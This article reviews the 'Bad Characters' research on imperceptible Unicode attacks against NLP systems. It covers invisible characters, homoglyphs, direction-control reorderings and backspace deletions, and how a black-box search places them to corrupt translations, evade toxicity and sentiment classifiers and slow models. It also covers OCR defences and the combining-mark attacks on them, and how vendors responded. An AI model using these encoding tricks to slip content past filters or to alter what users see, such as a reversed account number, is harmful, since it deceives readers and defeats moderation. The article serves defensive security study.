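# "Bad Characters" and imperceptible attacks on language-processing systems

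## How can text look the same to a reader and different to a model?

An imperceptible perturbation changes how a computer stores a text without changing the displayed text enough for a reader to notice. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) showed that such changes can spoil the output of natural language processing (NLP) systems, the software that translates, classifies and filters human language. A single change to a sentence could make the output much worse, and three were enough to break most of the models they tested. The attacks also worked on commercial services from Google and Microsoft.

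Nicholas Boucher, Ilia Shumailov and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge and Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto posted "Bad Characters" in June 2021. They presented it in San Francisco in May 2022 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. As a demonstration, the paper's title contains 1,000 invisible characters between "Bad" and "Characters".

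### From stored numbers to shapes on a screen

Computers store text as numbers. Nearly all of them now follow Unicode, a standard that assigns each character a number called a code point. The Latin small "a" has the code point U+0061 and the Cyrillic small "a" has U+0430. According to Boucher's doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (2024), Unicode has 143,859 characters across 154 scripts, besides emoji and many control characters, which are invisible but affect how the text around them appears. An encoding, usually UTF-8, then turns each code point into one to four bytes.

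To display a text, a program runs this process backwards. It recovers the code points from the bytes, looks up the characters, carries out any control characters, and draws a shape, or glyph, for each remaining character in the current font. Let r(s) be what the screen shows when the machine stores the string s. For almost any s, there are many other strings s′ with r(s′) = r(s). A reader sees only r(s), while a language model works on s.

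The model also receives s indirectly. A tokenizer first cuts it into units called tokens and looks up each one in a fixed vocabulary, where every entry has a list of numbers that the model learned in training. Early systems used a vocabulary of whole words and replaced everything else with a placeholder, the unknown token. Later tokenizers split rare words into common fragments, so an unfamiliar word usually becomes a series of familiar pieces. All five open-source models in the Cambridge experiments worked this way, but a character missing from the vocabulary can still become an unknown token.

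### Why text used to be the hard case

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a trained model give a wrong answer. Researchers first made them for image classifiers, which are fairly easy to fool this way. Each pixel is a number, so an attacker can change thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see, and the changes add up inside the model.

Words can't be changed in such small steps. Pajola and Conti (2021), in *Fall of Giants*, observe that adding 1 to "dog" means nothing, and that losing one letter turns "I hate you" into "I ate you". Earlier attacks on language models therefore mostly altered the wording, through misspellings, swapped synonyms or paraphrases. A careful reader can spot a misspelling, and a paraphrase may change the meaning. Boucher and his co-authors kept the wording and altered the encoding, where a change can be invisible.

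### The four kinds of perturbation

The simplest method inserts invisible characters, which are valid characters that take up no width, such as the zero-width space (U+200B). Each insertion makes the stored string one code point longer without changing the display. Between two words, the extra character typically reaches the model as an unknown token and leaves the words intact. Inside a word it does more harm, because it can also split the word so that the model receives fragments.

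*Bad Characters* includes a series of translations of the sentence "And I think about my father" by Facebook's English-to-French model. With one invisible character inserted after the first letter of "about", the translation contained the phrase "un bout de course". The leftover "bout" is also a French word, and the model seems to have copied it unchanged. With two insertions, one of them in the middle of "father", the translation referred to "ma masse adipeuse" ("my fatty mass"), evidently because the model had translated "fat".

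Homoglyphs are characters that look alike but have different code points. In a homoglyph attack, a lookalike replaces a character in the stored string, and the string keeps its length. If the vocabulary contains a token with the lookalike in it, the model uses numbers that it learned from rare and odd training text. Otherwise it gets an unknown token. "Bad Characters" reports that Google Translate in 2021 correctly turned the English input "paypal" into "PayPal" in Russian. With the Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin one, the service returned "папа", which means "father". Google's system is closed, so we can only guess exactly how it produced that answer. But a translator into Russian very probably has Cyrillic letters in its vocabulary, which suggests that misleading tokens caused the error rather than unknown ones.

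Reorderings exploit Unicode's support for scripts that run from right to left, such as Hebrew and Arabic. Text that mixes these with English needs rules for display order, which Unicode supplies in its Bidirectional Algorithm, along with control characters that override it. An attacker can store characters in the wrong order and add controls that make them display in the right one. The model receives the characters in the wrong order, plus the controls, which it handles like any other invisible character. The procedure in "Bad Characters" yields 2ⁿ⁻¹ different encodings of a string of n characters, or 524,288 for a string of 20. With ordinary words the result is mostly gibberish. For example, the French translator turned a reordered "A black box in your car?" into a long repetition of "c h a c h a".

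Scrambling is more dangerous with numbers because the result is still a number. In the paper's example, a reader sees an instruction to send money to account 1234. The stored digits are 4321, and a control character in front of them reverses them on the display. The translation model works from the stored order, so the French sentence gives the account as 4321. Boucher notes that NLP systems commonly drop a stray direction control during processing, so nothing reverses the digits in the translation. The French is fluent and accurately translates the stored text, so a person who sees only the translation has no reason to doubt it.

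Deletion attacks use control characters that remove text, such as backspace, which entered the ASCII standard in the 1960s for teletypes and punched tape. The attacker inserts a letter and then a backspace. A display that applies the backspace shows neither, but the model receives both. "Bad Characters" gives an example in which "This really is a must for our nation", altered this way, was translated into a French sentence about something essential for "la naissance de l'amour" (the birth of love).

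Why these altered tokens do so much damage is less clear than how they arise. Boucher and colleagues say the cause differs from model to model. In models built on attention, the mechanism by which each token's meaning draws on its neighbours, they expect unknown tokens to disrupt the processing of the words around them, but they did not isolate this effect. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of attacks on automated fact-checking, provides some support. It used the same kinds of change and also attributes their effect mainly to broken tokenization. Its automatic search for damaging changes often selected names and main verbs, the words that a claim depends on most. This fits a simple explanation in which the model loses the informative words and has to work with the rest.

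### How imperceptible are they?

"Bad Characters" counts a change to a string as imperceptible if a standards-compliant display program draws the altered string exactly like the original, or if any visual differences are "sufficiently subtle to go unnoticed by the average human reader using common fonts". The paper also allows an automated test in place of the human reader. Either a computer-vision model must be unable to distinguish images of the two strings, or the difference between their pixels must stay within a set limit.

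A computer can check whether two texts differ to a model. The claim that they look the same to a reader is about people, and "Bad Characters" includes no test on people. It judges visibility by the glyphs in GNU Unifont, a font with wide coverage of Unicode, and takes its homoglyphs from a Unicode Consortium list of characters that are meant to look identical. These are sensible proxies, and the strict homoglyph list strengthens the paper's case, but even a small reading experiment would have been useful.

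Two of the four kinds of attack depend on the font. A font designer can draw the zero-width space as a visible mark, or give the Latin and Cyrillic "a" different shapes. Boucher and colleagues concede this but reply that a few fonts dominate modern computing and that those fonts follow the intent of the Unicode standard. That seems right for everyday text, but a font that lacks a glyph for a rare character usually shows a visible box in its place.

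Other software can also reveal or remove the change. In *Attacking Neural Text Detectors*, Wolff and Wolff (2020) opened a text full of Cyrillic lookalikes in Google Docs, and the spell-checker underlined some, but not all, of the altered words in red. Boucher mentions that some PDF viewers strip invisible characters before they draw the page, so text copied from the page no longer contains the perturbation.

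Reorderings depend only on how a program handles text direction, not on the font. Most mature programs handle it similarly, though some control sequences give different results on different platforms.

Deletions fit the definition least well. The original paper describes them as generally independent of the platform, but most systems do not copy deleted text to the clipboard, so an attacker has to submit the bytes directly and cannot count on a victim to copy and paste them. The paper's website, *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*, instead describes deletions as platform dependent, and gives text printed by a Python program as a setting where they display as intended. Two years later, *Boosting Big Brother* (Boucher, Pajola and colleagues, 2023) reported that deletions left visible traces in most web browsers, and added that attackers would probably avoid them. On an ordinary web page,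 then, a deletion often fails the first part of the definition and may well fail the second.

Noise in an image becomes visible if an attacker adds enough of it, but Boucher concludes from the definition that an attacker can make effectively any number of encoding changes without a reader seeing them. This is clearly true of invisible characters in a font that handles them correctly, as the paper's title shows. It is less obvious for homoglyphs that are only near matches, because each one added to a word is another chance for the word to look odd.

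### Was this the first attack of its kind?

Boucher and colleagues describe their work as "the first class of attacks against modern NLP models that are imperceptible" and that leave the meaning intact. The word "modern" matters, because spammers had used the same tricks for years. Virus Bulletin's *Left-to-right override makes a return in spam* (2014) describes a phishing email that used direction controls to disguise its text, and the title implies that the trick was already old. In 2018 the security firm Avanan found attackers using zero-width characters to get past Microsoft's Office 365 filters. SANS, a security training organisation, says other invisible characters, such as the soft hyphen, have a far longer history in phishing. "Bad Characters" itself cites a 2018 discussion among developers of the SpamAssassin filter about zero-width characters in extortion emails. The practice has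 continued. The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used* describes a spam campaign that split words such as "funding" with invisible characters. Between 1 and 2.37 million of its messages were detected each weekday for about three months.

Replacing letters with lookalikes can fool language models as well as filters. In a paper posted in February 2020, Wolff and Wolff tested a detector of machine-written text built on RoBERTa, a neural language model of the same general type as those in the Cambridge study. The detector recognised 97.44% of 5,000 texts generated by OpenAI's GPT-2 as machine-written. When Wolff and Wolff replaced 1.5% of the characters, chosen at random among the letters "a" and "e", with Cyrillic lookalikes, it recognised only 13.57%. When they replaced every "a" and "e", it recognised 0.26%.

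To investigate why a homoglyph attack fooled a detector of machine-written text, one study used a small version of GPT-2 to measure how far down the model's list of predicted next words each actual word ranked. The average rank was about 14 for machine-written text, 128 for human text and 371 for the altered text. The altered text therefore resembled neither kind, and the detector labelled it human only because it did not look machine-written. *SilverSpeak* (2024) later extended the attack to seven detectors and five datasets, and could make every detector's verdicts almost uncorrelated with the truth.

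The closest precedent for using invisible characters is the "Zero-Width attack", which Pajola and Conti of the University of Padua published in April 2021, two months before the Cambridge paper. They took 1,094 hateful tweets and used a free sentiment tool to pick out the negative words. They made two altered versions of each tweet, one with a single zero-width character in the middle of every negative word and the other with one between all adjacent letters in those words. They sent the originals and both altered versions to 12 commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft for hate-speech detection, sentiment analysis, translation, and the analysis of tone and personality.

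Eleven of the 12 services gave different results on the altered tweets, and eight of those were strongly affected. The bar for "affected" was low, since any shift in the distribution of scores counted. Google's Perspective, a toxicity detector, qualified because its median score fell from 0.95 to 0.84 with one character per word, a drop too small to be much help to someone posting abuse. The median negativity score from Microsoft's sentiment service fell much further, from 0.95 to 0.24 with one character per word and to 0.05 with the heavier version. Scores from Amazon's sentiment service did not change.

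Pajola and Conti also trained six small classifiers, whose results help explain the spread. A word-level network misclassified 6.9% of negative tweets as positive before the attack and 37.8% after it. A character-level network that discarded unrecognised characters was immune, because removing the zero-width characters restored the original text.

So two of the four kinds had already appeared in published attacks on machine-learning models, and the claim to be first is too broad. The revised version of the Cambridge paper, from December 2021, cites neither Wolff and Wolff nor Pajola and Conti. The Cambridge group probably made its discovery independently of Pajola and Conti, whose work at Padua came out only two months before the Cambridge paper first appeared. The two groups later wrote *Boosting Big Brother* together.

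Boucher and colleagues still made substantial additions. They treated invisible characters, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions as cases of one gap between how text is stored and how it is displayed, and neither earlier paper had tried reorderings or deletions. They placed all four with a single automatic search, whereas Wolff and Wolff had swapped letters at random and Pajola and Conti had followed a fixed rule. They covered five tasks: translation, toxicity detection, sentiment analysis, name recognition, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their search could often steer a classifier to a particular wrong answer, whereas Pajola and Conti had listed as a limitation that their attacker could worsen an output but not choose it. The search could also find inputs that made a translation model run slowly, a goal the earlier papers had not pursued.

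## How were damaging changes found, and how much harm did they do?

An attacker can put an invisible character anywhere in a sentence. Boucher and colleagues treated the choice of position as an optimisation problem and used a program to search for the placements that did the most damage.

### What counts as a successful attack

Let f be a language-processing system and x a text, so that f(x) is the normal output, such as a French sentence or the label "toxic". The attacker applies a perturbation p and submits p(x), which looks the same as x on the screen. An integrity attack succeeds if f(p(x)) ≠ f(x). If the attacker wants a particular wrong output t, this is a targeted attack, which succeeds only if f(p(x)) = t. In an availability attack, the attacker wants to slow the system down, so the condition is time(f(p(x))) > time(f(x)).

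A budget b limits the perturbation: dist(x, p(x)) ≤ b, where dist can be any distance measure. The experiments used the number of separate changes. Extra changes usually stay hidden, so the budget's main use is to show how the damage grows with each change.

The attacks are black-box, meaning the attacker can query the model f as often as they like and see its output, but not its weights or internal state. For most of the classifiers, the output included the probability of each label. This helps a search because the probability of the correct label can drop long before the predicted label changes.

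A single changed word in a translation is enough to satisfy f(p(x)) ≠ f(x), so the program searched for the largest difference, measured by Levenshtein distance. This is the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. In a targeted attack, the program tried to minimise the distance to the chosen output, and in an availability attack, it tried to maximise the running time. For a classifier, probabilities are a more natural score. The search in *Fact-Saboteurs*, for example, minimised the fact-checking model's score for the correct answer.

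### How the search works

Many attacks on neural networks use gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in each input. Computing them requires access to the model's internals. The Cambridge group instead used differential evolution, which needs only a score for each candidate change. Storn and Price proposed the method in *Differential Evolution* (1997) for functions that may have no usable gradient.

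Each candidate is a list of numbers that encodes where the changes go and which characters they use.

1. Generate a population of random candidates. Apply each one to the text, run the model and record the score.
2. For each candidate p_j, pick three others at random, p_a, p_b and p_c, and compute p_a + F(p_b − p_c). The weight F, between 0 and 2, sets the size of the step. Suppose the number in question is a position in the sentence, the three candidates have 10, 14 and 6, and F is 0.5. The new position is 10 + 0.5 × (14 − 6) = 14.
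3. Build a trial candidate by crossover. Each number in the list comes from the new values with a fixed probability, CR, and otherwise from p_j. At least one number always comes from the new values.
4. Run the model on the trial. If it scores at least as well as p_j, it takes p_j's place.

The second step adapts the search to the differences between candidates, so it makes large jumps while they are scattered and smaller ones as they cluster. After the last round, the program returns the best candidate.

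The pseudocode in "Bad Characters" has p_b − p_b where it should have p_b − p_c. As written, the difference is always zero, so the search could only reshuffle its starting numbers. This is surely a misprint, because the pseudocode picks p_c and never uses it, but Boucher's thesis repeats the error. The pseudocode also omits a minus sign. It always keeps the higher score, but in a targeted attack the score is the distance from the target, which should be low. The accompanying text describes this step correctly.

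The group used 32 candidates and at most 10 rounds, with budgets from 0 to 5. Those settings imply at most 352 runs of the model for each altered text (32 to start with and 32 in each round), but the true number may have been higher. TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks on language models, now includes the method with the same two settings and passes them to the scientific software library SciPy. SciPy treats the population setting as a multiplier, so 32 means 32 candidates for every number in the list. If the original program worked the same way, the search was considerably wider than the paper's description suggests.

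One change meant inserting an invisible character, replacing a letter with a homoglyph, inserting a letter and its backspace (a deletion), or swapping two neighbouring characters (a reordering). A deletion adds two characters to the stored text and a reordering adds ten, so comparing the four kinds with the same number of changes favours reorderings.

### One sentence, five budgets

The mistranslations of "And I think about my father" come from a series in the appendix to "Bad Characters" that uses zero to five invisible characters. The scores are in BLEU, which measures how many words and short runs of words a translation shares with a reference translation.

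| Invisible characters | BLEU | The French output, roughly in English |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | And I think about my father. |
| 1 | 19.3 | And I think that it's a bit of a race for my father. |
| 2 | 12.4 | And I think that the worry about my fatty mass worries him. |
| 3 | 1.9 | A person's soul must not be confused with another person's soul. |
| 4 | 1.9 | A parent parent parent parent I think that a parent parent parent… |
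| 5 | 0.9 | And And And And And… Ma r. r. r. |

The positions of the characters differ from row to row, so the four-character version is not the three-character version with one more added.

A few wrong words can sharply lower the BLEU score of a sentence this short because they remove most of the possible matches. BLEU also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. The outputs with three and four characters have the same score, but the one with three is a fluent sentence about something else, while the one with four is obviously broken.

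This example is also unusual in starting from a perfect score. The chart of average scores in Boucher's thesis runs only from 0 to 35, so the model's ordinary translations scored far below 100 on average.

### Translation

The main translation experiment used a model from Fairseq, Facebook's open-source toolkit, and 500 sentences from a standard English-French test set. For all four kinds of change, the average BLEU score fell as more changes were allowed. The distance between the altered and normal translations grew roughly linearly and was largest for reorderings. Finding one altered sentence took an average of 432 seconds on a machine with a data-centre graphics processor, which is fast enough to attack a single message but slow for a large collection of texts.

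The group then used 500 sentences to look for sponge examples, inputs that make a model run slowly. Extra characters give the model more to process. Some homoglyphs also take longer to process than the letters they replace, so an attacker can slow the model without lengthening the text. Longer output probably slows it too, because a translation model generates one token at a time and a garbled translation can repeat words dozens of times.

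Reorderings caused by far the largest slowdown, which is unsurprising because each swap adds ten characters. Boucher puts the slowdown at a factor of at least two. The chart in the thesis has a scale that goes up to 12 times the normal running time, which suggests that the strongest attacks came close to that.

Earlier sponge examples, which Shumailov, Papernot and Anderson introduced with other colleagues, caused larger slowdowns. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) summarises their results as a roughly thirtyfold increase in time and energy on language models whose internals the attacker could see. In a black-box test on a commercial translation service, one input raised the response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. Those inputs looked odd, since one method inserted Chinese characters into Russian text. Boucher and colleagues present their smaller slowdown as a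 trade-off for text that looks normal and still makes sense.

An attacker may not find it worthwhile to make a sponge example invisible. Someone who floods a translation service with their own requests has no reader to deceive and can send gibberish. Invisibility is useful mainly when other people submit the text, such as when they translate a web page the attacker wrote. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey of the field, also notes that black-box searches for sponge examples can take prohibitively long, partly because the target gets slower as the search succeeds. In *Bad Characters*, the search took 420 seconds per sentence.

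The group had to pay for each query to Google Translate and Microsoft Azure, so it used only 20 sentences per service and cut the search to three rounds. It also kept the inputs under 50 characters. The attacks still lowered the translation scores, and sentences altered to attack one service also worked against the other. An attacker could therefore prepare a text on a service they can query freely and use it against one they can't. The results show that both commercial services were vulnerable, but 20 short sentences are too few to estimate reliably how vulnerable they were or to rank them.

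### Classifiers

The toxicity experiments used comments from Wikipedia discussions that human raters had marked as toxic. In a test of 250 sentences on IBM's open-source Toxic Content Classifier, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions cut performance by up to 75%. The search took only 18 seconds per sentence. The group tested 50 sentences on Google's Perspective and reports that performance fell there too. In one example from the thesis, five deletions lowered a toxicity model's rating of "You are a coward and a fool" from 96.8% likely to be toxic to 8.2%.

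"Bad Characters" also tested attacks on a RoBERTa model that Facebook had fine-tuned for textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On 500 examples, a single change significantly reduced accuracy. A second test, on 100 examples, tried to force each of the three answers in turn. With five changes, the most effective kind of attack produced the chosen answer 80.0% of the time.

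The overall success rate of 80% is inflated because one of the three targets is always the correct answer. Boucher and colleagues point out that about 33% of attempts would succeed with no changes to the text. Even if every attempt aimed at the correct answer succeeded, attempts to force a wrong answer still worked about 70% of the time.

The group also repeated the targeted attack with the probabilities hidden, so the search could use only the model's predicted label. Success fell only to 79.6%. This result is especially useful for judging real attacks because many deployed systems reveal only their decision. Hiding the probabilities would therefore be a poor defence.

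Attacks succeeded most often on named entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. The target was a BERT model that was then the default for this task on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In tests on 500 entries, attacks with five changes succeeded up to 90.2% of the time. The test was lenient, because an attack counted as a success if the model gave the chosen label to any token in the output, and many ordinary sentences already contain a person or a place. The group chose this rule because the changes break words into a varying number of pieces, which makes a token-by-token comparison difficult, but having more pieces also makes it more likely that one of them gets the chosen label.

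The sentiment analysis result is easier to interpret. The model, a smaller relative of BERT, sorted texts into six emotions, and the group tried to force each of the six on 500 texts. The best attack succeeded 79.2% of the time with five changes. For each text, one of the six targets was the emotion the model would have chosen anyway, so by the same arithmetic at least 75% of the attempts to force a wrong emotion worked. This looks slightly more impressive than the entailment result, even though the overall success rate is lower.

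### Where invisible characters failed

Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's toxicity classifier, the entity recogniser or the sentiment model. Boucher and colleagues suggest that either the training data contained these characters and the models learned to handle them, or the tokenizers discarded them.

The second explanation is much more likely, as the paper says of IBM's model. A model that had only learned to cope with the characters would probably still make occasional mistakes, and a search designed to find them would turn some up. If the tokenizer removes the characters first, their placement can't matter. This would also explain why reorderings and deletions still worked on the same three models, since stripping out the control characters leaves the letters in the wrong order or leaves the extra letters in place.

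The search used only three invisible characters, all zero-width, although Pajola and Conti had listed 24 that could serve the same purpose. A tokenizer that discards these three may let some of the others through, so these models were not necessarily safe from all invisible characters.

### How much do the results prove?

Boucher and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on the possible damage, because a longer search would probably find more harmful changes. Each attack also used only one kind of change, whereas a real attacker could combine several. The argument is sound for the attacker they assume, who can query the target hundreds of times per sentence. An attacker who gets only one attempt, or is blocked after a few dozen odd requests, might do less damage.

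Random changes may have worked almost as well as those found by search. Boucher mentions in the thesis that they tended to be quite effective, and that when the group made examples by hand, the first or second random attempt usually achieved the goal, especially against classifiers. Wolff and Wolff had also fooled their detector with letters chosen at random. This makes the weakness more serious, since an attacker may hardly need a search. "Bad Characters" does not systematically compare searched and random placements, so it is hard to say how much differential evolution contributed. For the same reason, it is unclear why attacks transferred between Google and Microsoft. The search may have found weak points that both services share, or almost any change may have hurt both.

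The group compared its attacks with five earlier methods that make visible changes. On the entailment model, imperceptible attacks with a budget of 10 changes did about as well as the visible ones, so their advantage is concealment. The group did not test larger budgets in this comparison, though an attacker could use them.

"Bad Characters" says in its abstract that one change can "significantly reduce the performance of vulnerable models" and that with three changes "most models can be functionally broken". The results support the first claim well, since one change clearly hurt the entailment model and one invisible character ruined the translation of the sentence about the father. The claim also covers only "vulnerable" models, so it is consistent with some models ignoring invisible characters.

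The second claim is harder to check because the paper never defines "functionally broken" and the success rates in its text, from 79.2% to 90.2%, are all for five changes. Its charts do show performance getting steadily worse as the budget rises, and three changes turned the father sentence into one about souls. "Most models" is plausible if the attacker may pick the best kind of change for each model, but it would be too strong for invisible characters alone. Boucher's thesis makes a stronger claim, that untargeted attacks drove performance on the benchmarks "to near zero". That overstates the result for IBM's classifier, where the reported fall was at most 75%.

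## What defences work, and what did the vendors do?

Developers can defend a model by cleaning the stored text before the model reads it, or by giving the model the displayed text instead. Cleaning works well against three of the four kinds of perturbation, but homoglyphs are harder to remove.

### Cleaning the text

Deletions are the easiest to defend against. Boucher suspects that few models have a legitimate use for a stored backspace, so a program can apply the deletion before passing the text on, or raise a warning, with almost no overhead.

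A program can defend against invisible characters by stripping out everything on a standard list. Boucher reasons that these characters generally affect formatting, not meaning, which is true of English but less so of some other languages. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner inside many ordinary words, and Khmer writers use the zero-width space to mark where words end. The zero-width joiner holds composite emoji together. The Cambridge search used exactly these three characters. Stripping them from Persian usually leaves readable text with misspelled words, which is a small problem for a toxicity filter but a bigger one for a translator. Developers who need to keep the characters could add them to the model's vocabulary so that they no longer become unknown tokens.

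Stripping the direction controls from a model's input does not stop a reordering attack, because the letters stay in the wrong order. Boucher suggests stripping them from the user's display, so that the user sees the same scrambled text that the model receives. Alternatively, a program can apply the Bidirectional Algorithm and give the model the characters in the order a screen would show them. In the bank transfer example, the model would then receive account 1234.

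Putting text into screen order needs care with Hebrew and Arabic, which Boucher does not discuss. Computers store both languages in reading order and reverse the letters only for display. If a program put a whole Hebrew sentence into left-to-right screen order, the model would receive every word backwards. The program should undo suspicious direction overrides and leave ordinary right-to-left text alone.

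A simpler option is to warn about direction controls, but many warnings would be false. In 2021 the code-sharing site GitHub searched more than a billion code changes for controls that were opened but not closed. It found 7,444 such changes, about seven per million, and 98.8% of the results were false positives. Some came from malformed strings in right-to-left languages, and Boucher suspects that programming tools had wrongly inserted most of the rest. Ordinary messages in Arabic or Hebrew would probably trigger warnings far more often.

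A program can remove homoglyphs by replacing each rare lookalike with its common form. This requires a list of lookalikes, and Boucher calls compiling it "a daunting task" because Unicode is so large, though software that compares the shapes of characters could help. Applying a single list to all text would also corrupt Russian text, where the Cyrillic "а" is the normal letter.

Boucher therefore proposes checking each word separately. People often mix languages within a sentence but rarely mix alphabets within a word, so a word with both Latin and Cyrillic letters is suspicious. The program can raise an alarm or convert the odd letters to the word's main alphabet. It should not drop the word, because an attacker could then delete a "not" by altering one of its letters.

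This check misses lookalikes within one alphabet, such as the small "l" and capital "I" in some fonts. It also misses words made entirely of lookalikes from another alphabet, including one-letter words such as "a". It would also flag some legitimate text, such as the unit "μm" when typed with a Greek "μ" and a Latin "m".

### Would a better tokenizer be enough?

Boucher argues that adding the missing characters to the vocabulary would not solve the problem. It gets rid of the unknown tokens, but the model still receives sequences unlike those it was trained on, which can disrupt how it processes the surrounding words. The same applies to models that work directly from code points instead of a fixed vocabulary. Reordering attacks would still work even if the model had learned every control character.

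The argument is convincing for reorderings and deletions. For invisible characters, it depends on what "better" means, because a tokenizer that discards them is in effect cleaning the text. The tokenizers of the three resistant models probably did this.

### Reading the text from an image

Boucher also proposes a general defence that doesn't require retraining the model. A program draws the text as an image, optical character recognition (OCR) software turns the image back into characters, and the model receives the result. Invisible characters leave no mark on the image, and a lookalike should come back as the common letter it resembles.

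The Cambridge group tested this defence on Facebook's English-French translator, using the 500 altered sentences it had made for each kind of attack. It rendered them in GNU Unifont and read them with Tesseract, an OCR program it had tuned to that font. The defence stopped every invisible-character, reordering and deletion attack and most of the homoglyph attacks. It also lowered the baseline BLEU score by 6.2%, because Tesseract sometimes misread ordinary text.

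OCR is probably less valuable than these results suggest. The group's program resolved control sequences before it drew the image, and that step should defeat deletions by itself. Simple filters should work about as well against invisible characters, reorderings and deletions, without OCR's loss of translation quality, although with OCR the developer doesn't have to list every invisible character.

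OCR adds the most protection against homoglyphs, but it was also least reliable against them. Tesseract misread homoglyphs more often than ordinary letters, so the defence weakened as the number of changes rose. An OCR program should return the same text for identical images, so some homoglyphs probably did not look exactly like the letters they replaced when rendered in Unifont. In those cases, the attack would not have been fully invisible.

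The test also favoured the defence, because the group had searched for text changes that damaged the output of a translator without OCR. An attacker who knew about the OCR step could look for changes that survive it. Researchers already had reason to expect this, since *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* had described attacks on OCR software in 2018.

### Attacking the image

In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) searched for such changes using combining marks, which are Unicode characters that add an accent or other small mark to the preceding letter. An attacker who can submit only text cannot directly control the image's pixels, but each combining mark changes a few of them.

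The group reused its earlier search method and settings, with up to five marks per text, and made 500 altered texts for each limit on the number of marks. It attacked two models that read text through TrOCR, Microsoft's OCR program. It also attacked a translator that works directly from images of text, and a question-answering model built on Google's CANINE, which reads code points without a fixed vocabulary.

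| System | Measure | No marks | Five marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-French translator behind OCR | chrF | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| IBM's toxicity classifier behind OCR | Correct answers | 87.6% | 31.8% |
| German-English translator that reads images | chrF | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| Question answering with CANINE | F1 | 67.6 | 5.0 |

The chrF score measures how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a reference, and F1 measures how much an answer overlaps with the correct one. Two combining marks were enough to push the toxicity classifier below 50%. CANINE, which has no vocabulary for input to fall outside, did worst of all, which supports Boucher's view of tokenizers. The group did not run the same attack on the translator and classifier without OCR, so its results do not show whether OCR helps or hurts against combining marks.

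These marks are visible, unlike the original perturbations, so the group tested whether people could still read the text. It recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and discarded six poor responses. The participants retyped short sentences without the marks, and between 93.3% and 97.9% got each reported sentence right. They also judged whether 12 marked sentences were toxic. Between 93.8% and 99.0% of them correctly judged each of the six sentences that TrOCR and IBM's classifier had got wrong. The lowest score on any of the 12 was 80.4%, for "this band sucks anyways", where people may have disagreed about what counts as toxic.

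The study shows that people can read the altered sentences. Boucher and colleagues also conclude that the marks do not affect human accuracy, but no participants judged the same sentences without marks, so a small effect is possible. The study also did not test whether the marks would make readers suspicious. Visible marks are no great obstacle for someone posting abuse, who only needs to be understood, but they would be a much bigger problem for an attacker who wants a victim to trust an altered payment instruction.

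The proposed fix is to strip combining marks before drawing the text. This would stop the attacks in the experiments, but the suggested filter covers only 112 of the 256 combining marks the paper counts in Unicode. Filtering would also damage text in some languages. Unicode can store "é" either as one character or as "e" plus a combining mark, and the filter turns the two-part version into a plain "e". Some Yoruba letters can be stored only with combining marks. Where a model needs the marks, the researchers suggest training it on altered examples, but warn that the model may then learn to recognise characters that people can no longer decipher.

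OCR is therefore a reasonable extra layer against homoglyphs, after simpler filters have dealt with the other attacks, rather than the catch-all that Boucher first proposed. The developer must also choose a font and split long texts across images of a fixed size, and both steps can introduce new errors.

### What the vendors changed

The Cambridge group notified the organisations whose models it had broken and suggested defences ranging from simple filters to OCR. It wrote to contacts at the companies instead of using bug bounty schemes, which pay for reports of security flaws, because it doubted that they covered machine learning.

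In his thesis, submitted in December 2023, Boucher wrote that "virtually no changes have been made" in more than two years. The exception was Google Translate, which appeared to resist homoglyphs and invisible characters but was still vulnerable to direction controls, the characters behind the altered account number. This is the last known test of the vendors' fixes, and Boucher gives no scores for it, so it is a poor guide to how the services behave in late 2026.

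Perspective, Google's toxicity detector, will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to the *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* from Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it. Jigsaw cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with moving to another one. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found that Jigsaw had retrained the model without fixed versions or a log of changes. Outsiders would therefore have struggled to trace any fix. Websites that replace Perspective will have to check for themselves how the new tool handles altered text.

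### Why did the attack on source code get a faster response?

While working on language models, the group found a related attack on computer programs, which it called Trojan Source. An attacker places direction controls in a program's comments or text strings, so that a human reviewer sees different instructions from those the computer runs. The group began reporting the attack in July 2021 and published it 99 days later. *Talking Trojan* (2022) compares the responses to the two attacks.

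Many organisations acted on Trojan Source. GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and editors such as Visual Studio Code changed how they display code. The makers of the Rust compiler, which turns Rust code into software, released a warning on the day of publication, and the GCC compiler gained one later. Of the 13 organisations that the group contacted first, nine had bug bounty programmes and five paid a total of $11,232.

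The vendors' response was far from complete. Oracle, which maintains Java, closed the report as "Not a Bug", and the Go and C# teams made no commitments. Even the organisations that acted tended to fix only part of the problem. GitHub added warnings for direction controls but apparently not for homoglyphs or invisible characters, while Google Translate addressed homoglyphs and invisible characters but apparently not direction controls.

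Boucher offers several explanations for the weaker response from the makers of language models. Retraining a large model takes time and money. Data scientists are less used to shipping urgent fixes than people who build operating systems, and expectations of reliability differ. Trojan Source received much more press coverage. Language-model technology and its market are also less mature.

The cost of retraining explains little about the vendors' response, because most of the defences that Boucher recommends clean the text before it reaches the model. Cost could have affected their response only if they wrongly believed that they had to retrain.

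Boucher also thinks that security teams and language teams each expect the other to solve the problem. That is plausible, but the same thing happened with Trojan Source, where compiler teams and editor teams could each blame the other's tools. However, code usually passes through several tools, any of which can warn the programmer, while someone using an online translator usually has no second safeguard.

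Press coverage cannot directly explain the fixes released on the day of publication, because developers must have prepared them earlier. The deadline for public disclosure may have pushed them to act. Coverage probably helped afterwards. The team behind the Julia programming language received no advance notice and fixed the problem after it became public.

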